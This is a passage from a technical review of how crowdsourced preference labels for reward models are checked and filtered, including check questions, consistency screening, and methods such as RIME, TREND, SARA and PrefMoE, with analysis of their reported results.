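Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 100 would reduce it by a factor of about 2.4. More questions help, but much less than the pass-mark table suggests, because the table is based on fixed accuracies. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred check questions, and warn that annotators can more easily defeat a system with fewer. If each person gives only 20 labels, a test of that size would be longer than the labeling job.

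The result depends on annotators knowing the rules and caring about the bonus. An annotator who never learns the pass mark can't aim for it as precisely. The analysis still suggests setting the pass mark close to the accuracy the researcher wants, because a lower mark lets annotators put in less effort.

### Checks without a right answer

No expert can supply the right label for a matter of taste, but researchers can repeat a question later and check whether the annotator gives the same answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without a stable opinion, and that such answers shouldn't count as preferences. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a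 100-point scale.

Screening can therefore change what a model learns from the labels, as well as how noisy they are. But the size of the change doesn't show that the new majority labels are better. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities, because each prompt would have fewer votes. Inconsistent annotators may also hold different views from the others, in which case removing them removes those views too.

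Consistency checks also miss annotators who make the same mistake every time, such as always confusing the two buttons or applying the wrong criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. They recommend fixing the question in such cases, and dropping or down-weighting people only when their answers show no stable preference.

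### Correcting the instructions instead of rejecting people

The last step of the Uni-RLHF pipeline is to revise the task description. If many annotators fail the same check question, the cause is more likely to be the instructions than the annotators. Rejecting those annotators would reduce the number of labels without making the instructions any clearer.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that judge answers about images, used three annotators per example. After the researchers improved the instructions, the rate at which all three agreed on whether an answer was correct rose from 0.61 to 0.75. For comparisons between two answers, the rate of non-disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

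If all disagreement about correctness came from independent mistakes, these rates would put individual accuracy at 85% before the change and 91% after it. By the effective-label rule, each label would then be worth 39% more, compared with the 10% gain from filtering in the example above, without discarding anything. But this assumption favors the new instructions, because they can also make people agree by giving them all the same arbitrary rule.

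Some teams check labels much more thoroughly. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, employed 29 professional annotators. Two of them labelled each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. When they differed, they discussed the case using the written guidelines, and unresolved cases went up through several teams to the algorithm developers. Each annotator completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, including time for checking facts. At that rate, labelling 2,000 items twice would take one annotator 100 working days. Crowdsourced comparisons of short clips are attractive mainly because people can make each one in a few seconds, and a procedure like this would remove that advantage.

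### From better labels to better agents

All of these measurements assess the labels rather than the model trained on them. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on collecting preferences from ordinary users of language models, says that the effect of annotation quality on the final model can be difficult to measure. One reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that companies train language models on a mixture of human and machine-made data from many sources, so no one can trace the result back to a single annotator.

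Offline control tasks don't have this problem, because each dataset has its own labels and researchers can retrain the agent as often as they like. In the earlier experiments, flipping 10% of labels barely changed the average scores. So if the left-turn annotators were already right 90% of the time before the filter, raising this to 98% might make no visible difference to the agent. The filter would matter more if it removed people who all misread the same rule.

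The filter may have helped crowdsourced labels beat scripted ones on the left turn, but unfiltered labels might have done just as well. Researchers could find out by training agents on three sets: all the labels, the filtered labels, and a random selection of the same size as the filtered set. The random selection separates the effect of better labels from the effect of having fewer. If the filtered labels beat the random selection but not the full set, the filter improved the average label but discarded too many labels.

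## How well do filters applied after collection work?

A filter applied after collection compares each label with what a reward model has learned from the other labels, so unlike check questions, it needs no expert. When researchers flip 20% or 30% of the labels at random, such a filter can double an agent's score. The gains are smaller on labels from real people, and it is harder to tell whether the filter caused them.

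### How a filter recognises a wrong label

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later. A partly trained reward model therefore predicts most correct labels well but gives random errors a low probability. Suppose it gives one clip in a pair a 95% chance of being preferred. A label for that clip has a loss of −ln 0.95, or 0.05, while a label for the other clip has a loss of −ln 0.05, or 3.0. A filter with a threshold between these values can drop or flip the second label. If training continues too long, the model also memorises the wrong labels, and their losses shrink.

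A surprising label isn't always wrong. Suppose the model's probability p for the clip that a careful annotator would choose is accurate, and a share e of all labels is flipped at random. The odds that a label against the prediction is wrong are then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{e}{1-e}$$

The table converts these odds into probabilities.

| Model's confidence in the other clip | 5% of labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
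|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 83% | 93% |
| 80% | 17% | 50% | 73% |
| 60% | 7% | 27% | 50% |

If annotators are right 95% of the time, half of the labels that contradict a prediction made with 95% confidence are correct. Flipping such a label is more likely to help than to harm only when the model's confidence is higher than the annotators' accuracy. Filtering therefore works best when there are many labeling errors and the model is already good, but many errors also make it harder to train a good model.

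### RIME: keep, drop or flip

*RIME* adds a filter to PEBBLE, the online method that lets an agent explore before it asks for labels. It has three parts:

1. **Warm start.** While exploring, the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states. RIME trains the reward model to predict this reward, so the model has learned something before the first labels arrive. The agent also keeps the value estimates it learned while exploring, which PEBBLE resets.
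2. **Threshold for trusted labels.** The reward model trains only on labels whose loss is below a threshold, which changes during training.
3. **Threshold for flipping.** If the loss is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, RIME reverses the label. The model must have given the label a probability of less than one in a thousand.

RIME leaves out labels that fall between the two thresholds, but it checks every label again at the next update, so a dropped label can return.

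The threshold for trusted labels comes from a short proof. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ). The wrong answer gets at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so a wrong label has a loss of at least

$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If correct labels have losses of at most ρ = 0.2, wrong ones have losses of at least 1.7. RIME estimates ρ from the highest loss among the labels it used in the previous update, then adds a margin of one to three standard deviations of the losses. The margin is widest early in training, when the agent's behaviour is changing quickly and even correct labels can have high losses.

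The proof doesn't hold for close pairs. Once ρ reaches 0.69, the loss of a label to which the model assigns a 50% probability, correct and wrong labels can have the same loss. By the end of training, the threshold had settled at 0.97 for a walking robot and 0.71 for a robot arm pressing a button. A label has a loss of 0.71 when the model assigns it a 49% probability, so by then RIME was dropping almost every label on the button task that contradicted the model's prediction.

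#### Scores at each error rate

The table compares PEBBLE without a filter to RIME, with both given the same number of scripted labels. The first two rows show returns and the last two show success rates in percent, each averaged over five runs.

| Task | Labels | 10% flipped, PEBBLE → RIME | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 749 → 909 | 490 → 806 | 230 → 493 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 292 → 484 | 171 → 400 | 125 → 117 |
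| Button press | 10,000 | 93.1 → 99.9 | 21.6 → 92.2 | 17.8 → 38.8 |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 36.6 → 46.5 | 20.0 → 41.2 | 15.7 → 1.8 |

RIME scores higher in ten of the twelve comparisons. The two exceptions, Quadruped and Hammer, are both at a 30% label error rate, and RIME improved on both with more labels. It reached 301 on Quadruped with 4,000 labels, compared with 165 for PEBBLE, and 58.5% on Hammer with 80,000 labels. The filter can only find errors if the reward model has enough correct labels to learn from. The Hammer results vary too much to be strong evidence, since the score of 41.2 has a standard deviation of 48.

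Even with error-free labels, RIME scored 959 on Walker and PEBBLE scored 877, so some of RIME's gain is unrelated to wrong labels. To separate the effects, the researchers removed parts of the method and trained on the button task with 20,000 labels, 30% of them flipped. PEBBLE succeeded 22% of the time. The warm start alone raised this to 26%, the two thresholds alone to 65%, and all three parts together to 80%.

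Adaptive denoising training (ADT), a simpler filter, did nearly as well as RIME on some tasks. It drops the labels with the highest losses, gradually increasing the share it drops from zero to 30%. With 30% of labels flipped, ADT reached 74% on the button task, compared with 80% for RIME, and 295 on Quadruped, compared with 301. On Walker it reached only 572, compared with 741. ADT had an advantage in this test because its 30% limit matched the true error rate, which nobody knows in advance with real annotators.

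RIME can also handle only a limited amount of label noise. It failed on Walker with 45% of labels flipped and on Cheetah, a running robot, with 40%. Ten times as many labels raised the scores but didn't prevent the failure.

### TREND: three models that choose labels for one another

A reward model that chooses its own training labels can perpetuate an early mistake by dropping the labels that would correct it and keeping those that agree with it. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by training three reward models with different starting weights. Each model picks the 60% of labels with the lowest loss for another model to train on. The first chooses for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first. Because the models make different mistakes, a label that one wrongly rejects may still reach another.

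TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The agent imitates them before training and keeps learning from them throughout, so part of its training data contains no label errors.

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three robot-arm tasks with 20%, 30% and 40% of scripted labels flipped. They give the scores for each rate only as learning curves, where TREND beats PEBBLE and RIME at every rate, even when those methods get the same demonstrations. With 40% of labels flipped, TREND succeeds more than 80% of the time on all three tasks.

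With 40% of labels flipped on the button task, PEBBLE failed completely. Exchanging labels between models raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. More than half of TREND's success rate on this task therefore came from adding correct data rather than removing wrong labels. In another test, models that selected their own low-loss labels did better than PEBBLE but worse than models that selected labels for one another.

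#### What the selection keeps

On the Hammer task with 40% of labels flipped, about 80% of the labels TREND selected were correct. Out of 1,000 labels, it would keep about 480 correct and 120 wrong ones, and discard 120 correct and 280 wrong ones. By the effective-label rule, the full set is equivalent to 40 clean labels and the selected set to 216. This overstates the gain, because the models already predicted the selected labels well, so these labels add less information than a random set of equal accuracy.

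With 10% of labels flipped, the same rule predicts that even a perfect filter would do slightly worse than no filter if it kept only 600 of 1,000 labels, because the full set is worth 640 correct labels. Huang and colleagues suggest keeping a share of labels close to the estimated share that are correct, which requires estimating the error rate, for example with check questions.

TREND was also tested on real labelling errors rather than injected ones, using labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model. On a task where the arm opens a drawer, the model labelled 36.4% of the pairs incorrectly. An agent trained on all of these labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration, while TREND reached about 90%. On the other two tasks, up to half of the model's labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

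### Methods that keep every label

Instead of removing suspicious labels, a method can use a model that suffers less from them. Rajaram and colleagues do this in SARA by breaking up the pairs. They put all preferred clips in one set and all rejected clips in another, with both clips from a tie going into both sets. SARA then learns a reward in three steps:

1. One network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and a second network summarises a group of clips in a single list.
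2. In every round of training, SARA splits each set at random into two groups and summarises each group. Training makes the summaries of preferred groups more alike and less like those of the rejected groups.
3. After training, SARA summarises the whole preferred set. The reward at each step is the similarity between the agent's behaviour so far and this summary, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A flipped label puts two clips in the wrong sets, but each is only one of a hundred or more clips in its set. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the same error pushes the two clips' rewards directly in the wrong direction.

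The drawback is that SARA ignores which clips the annotator compared, so a mediocre clip that beat a terrible one counts as preferred. If pairs were random and labels had no errors, a quarter of the preferred clips would still come from the worse half of all clips, because both clips in a quarter of pairs would come from that half.

Working with whole sets made SARA more robust. Rajaram and colleagues compared it with a version that contrasted single clips and then fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model. With 20% of labels flipped on walker2d-medium-replay, SARA scored 76.3 and the other version scored 57.2. On walker2d-medium-expert, where almost any reward produces a good agent, the two performed about the same. They also cite a related test on language models by Sun and colleagues (2025), who trained a classifier to predict whether a single response was the preferred one. The classifier did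 better than Bradley-Terry models when more than 10% of labels were wrong.

#### Several reward experts

SARA looks for what preferred clips have in common, which suits annotators who share a criterion but make mistakes. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, a different team from the one behind *Uni-RLHF*, start from the assumption that annotators use different criteria. Their reward model contains four smaller networks, called experts, and a router that decides how much weight each expert gets for a given clip:

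$$\hat{r}_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\, \hat{r}^k_t(\sigma)$$

Here r̂ᵏₜ(σ) is the reward that expert k gives to step t of clip σ, gₖ(σ) is the expert's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for using the experts unevenly. Without the penalty, one expert came to dominate within 1,000 passes through the data.

PrefMoE's router receives the clip as input, but not the identity of the person who labelled it. If two annotators choose different clips from the same pair, PrefMoE makes the same prediction for both, and at least one label must contradict it. Its experts can therefore apply different criteria to different kinds of behaviour, but they can't model differences between annotators. That would require tracking who gave each label, as methods with reliability weights do.

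### What the methods gain on human labels

#### Five students and a backflip

*RIME* includes a small test in which five students from unrelated subjects labelled clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot, knowing only that it should do backflips. Each student labelled clips for both RIME and PEBBLE in a mixed order, without knowing which method had produced them. With 100 labels, RIME trained Hopper to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

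Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a backflip reward written by experts. If all of these were random errors, 100 labels would carry only about as much information as four clean ones. Many of the contradictions therefore probably had other causes, such as closely matched pairs or a different idea of a good backflip. The test doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because the PEBBLE agent lacked a warm start as well as the filter.

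#### Labels from researchers

Rajaram and colleagues applied the ADT filter to the Preference Transformer and trained it on human labels, both as collected and with some flipped. The table shows average scores over the six datasets used in their other flip experiments.

| Human labels flipped | All labels used | Labels with the highest losses dropped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 |
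| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 |

Dropping labels helped only after the researchers had added many errors. With the original labels, it lowered the average slightly. The differences are small compared with the spread between runs, so any one of them could be due to chance, but they follow the pattern the odds formula predicts.

SARA gained little on the original labels either. It averaged one point higher than the Preference Transformer, scoring higher on three datasets and lower on the other three. Rajaram and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage (p < 0.01), but their test combines all four flip rates. It treats each method's 24 scores as independent, although they come from only six datasets. These labels also came from researchers, so the results don't show how SARA would do with crowdsourced labels.

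#### Labels from a crowd

Yuan, Wang and colleagues adapted RIME's filter to a fixed set of labels and compared it with their own method. They used the crowdsourced labels from *Uni-RLHF* for locomotion and AntMaze, and labels from ten people for five robot-arm tasks. They trained all agents with IQL. The table shows normalized scores for locomotion and AntMaze and success rates for the robot arm, averaged over five runs.

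| Tasks | Plain network | Plain networks with RIME's filter | Transformer with one expert | PrefMoE, four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (six datasets) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| AntMaze (two datasets) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (five tasks) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The paper gives PrefMoE's locomotion average as 84.3, but the six scores it lists average 83.5.

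Filtering the crowdsourced labels added five to seven points, as did using four experts instead of one. Replacing the plain network with a transformer added far more than filtering. Yuan, Wang and colleagues also flipped some of the crowdsourced locomotion labels. The filtered plain network clearly beat the unfiltered transformer only when they had flipped an extra 30%, scoring 59.8 to the transformer's 57.0.

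The filter's largest gain is doubtful. On hopper-medium-replay, it raised the plain network's score from 27.5 to 44.8, but the *Uni-RLHF* experiments had reached 87.1 with the same crowdsourced labels, a plain network and the same offline algorithm. PrefMoE scored 85.8, which is no better. Because the unfiltered baseline was about 60 points below the *Uni-RLHF* result, much of the filter's gain could have come from something other than correcting for wrong labels. On the other five locomotion datasets, the filter raised scores by 4.5 points on average.

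The same paper varied the number of annotators on the locomotion tasks, using labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people while keeping the number of pairs the same. With ten annotators, PrefMoE and the one-expert transformer scored about the same. As the pool grew, PrefMoE's score hardly changed, while the transformer's fell sharply. This suggests that a larger crowd brings in more conflicting criteria, which make a single reward model perform worse. However, the paper doesn't explain how ten people's labels could cover the same number of pairs. If 100 people had shared 2,000 pairs equally, ten of them would have labeled only 200.

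### Where filters fail

Filters based on loss often drop correct labels on hard pairs. On the robot-arm tasks, RIME's filter lowered the success rate on three of five tasks. Yuan, Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the labels it removed were judgments about ambiguous moments, such as when the arm has just touched an object, rather than errors. The drops are only two to three points, so chance could also explain them. The filter did at least as well as the plain network on all three datasets of expert locomotion recordings, so the scores don't support the researchers' claim that the same thing happened there.

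When annotators share an error, a filter that removes high-loss labels discards the correct ones, because the reward model learns to predict the error. If 90 of 100 annotators misjudge a walking robot because it leans forward, each wrong label has a loss of about 0.1 and each correct one 2.3, so the filter removes the ten correct labels. Having three models choose labels for one another doesn't solve this, because all three learn the same error from the same labels.

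A filter can also make things worse if it starts before the model has learned much. *RIME* tested fixed thresholds on Walker with 1,000 labels, 30% of them flipped:

| Threshold for trusted labels | Return |
|---|---|
| No filter (PEBBLE) | 431 |
| 0.5 | 98 |
| 0.7 | 179 |
| 0.9 | 256 |
| 1.1 | 468 |
| 1.3 | 325 |
| Changing during training (RIME) | 741 |

Four of the five fixed thresholds did worse than no filter. With a threshold of 0.5, the model trains only on labels to which it already gives a probability of at least 61%. Early in training, these are the labels that happen to match its initial guesses, which is also why the warm start mattered. On Walker with 500 labels and 10% flipped, the two thresholds without a warm start scored 688, compared with 749 for PEBBLE, though this difference could be chance. On the button task, however, where 20,000 labels were available, every fixed threshold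 beat PEBBLE.

### When a filter removes a minority view

A filter can also drop correct labels from people with a minority preference. Suppose 65% of annotators prefer the faster of two walking robots and 35% prefer the steadier one. Under a reward model that has learned this split, a label for the steadier robot has a loss of 1.05. This is above RIME's final threshold on Walker, 0.97, so the filter would drop all the labels for the steadier robot. The remaining labels would all favour the faster robot, and the model would learn to predict that almost everyone prefers it.

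Ghafouri and colleagues studied this problem with a filter that removes whole annotators. They used a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a language model were, from 0 to 100. For each person and each topic, such as self-harm, they calculated an inconsistency ratio:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the topic}}{\text{average variance within random groups of the person's ratings}}$$

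They then split the annotators at the median ratio into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. For each request, they repeatedly drew five people from the whole group or from one of the halves, and took the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful.

Filtering appears to have changed fewer verdicts than the reported 18.6%. Verdicts from the consistent half of the annotators differed from the full group's on 17 requests, and verdicts from the inconsistent half differed on 11. The total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150 requests. If the reported figure combines the two counts, removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of the verdicts. The reported 13.2-point shift in ratings is the difference between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much.

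#### Removing errors

The filter may correct the verdicts by removing answers that express no real opinion. One annotator rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls as 100 and a reworded version as 0. When annotators rated two requests with the same meaning, their ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' age, income, politics and other characteristics hardly predicted their inconsistency, so the filter doesn't seem to exclude a particular social group. Some inconsistent annotators had passed attention checks, so these checks wouldn't catch them all.

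#### Changing whose preferences count

The filter may instead replace one standard of harm with a stricter one. The consistent half rated requests as more harmful, so a model trained only on their answers would refuse more often. The ratio may also classify some careful people as inconsistent. Suppose an annotator rates five requests about weapons as 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from a history question to building instructions. If this person's ratings vary just as much within random groups, the ratio is 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Someone who rates everything about weapons as 90 and everything about money as 10 gets a ratio of zero on both topics. People who judge by topic therefore score as more consistent than people who judge each request by its details.

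Random noise could explain why the inconsistent half was more permissive, although Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it can't. On a scale from 0 to 100, random answers average 50. If the correct ratings average 76 and someone answers at random half of the time, their average falls to 63. This would produce the same 13-point gap without anyone holding a more permissive view.

The two readings imply different ratings for mild requests. When consistent annotators rate a request well below 50, random answers would pull the inconsistent half's average up toward the middle of the scale, while a permissive standard would keep it at least as low as the consistent annotators' average. The researchers could check this with the ratings they already have.

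Repeated questions would be a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 others between each item and its repeat. An annotator who contradicts the majority both times probably holds a different view, or misreads the question the same way each time. The repeats add about 1% to the work of someone who labels 2,000 items, but they would almost double the work of a crowd worker who labels only 20 pairs.
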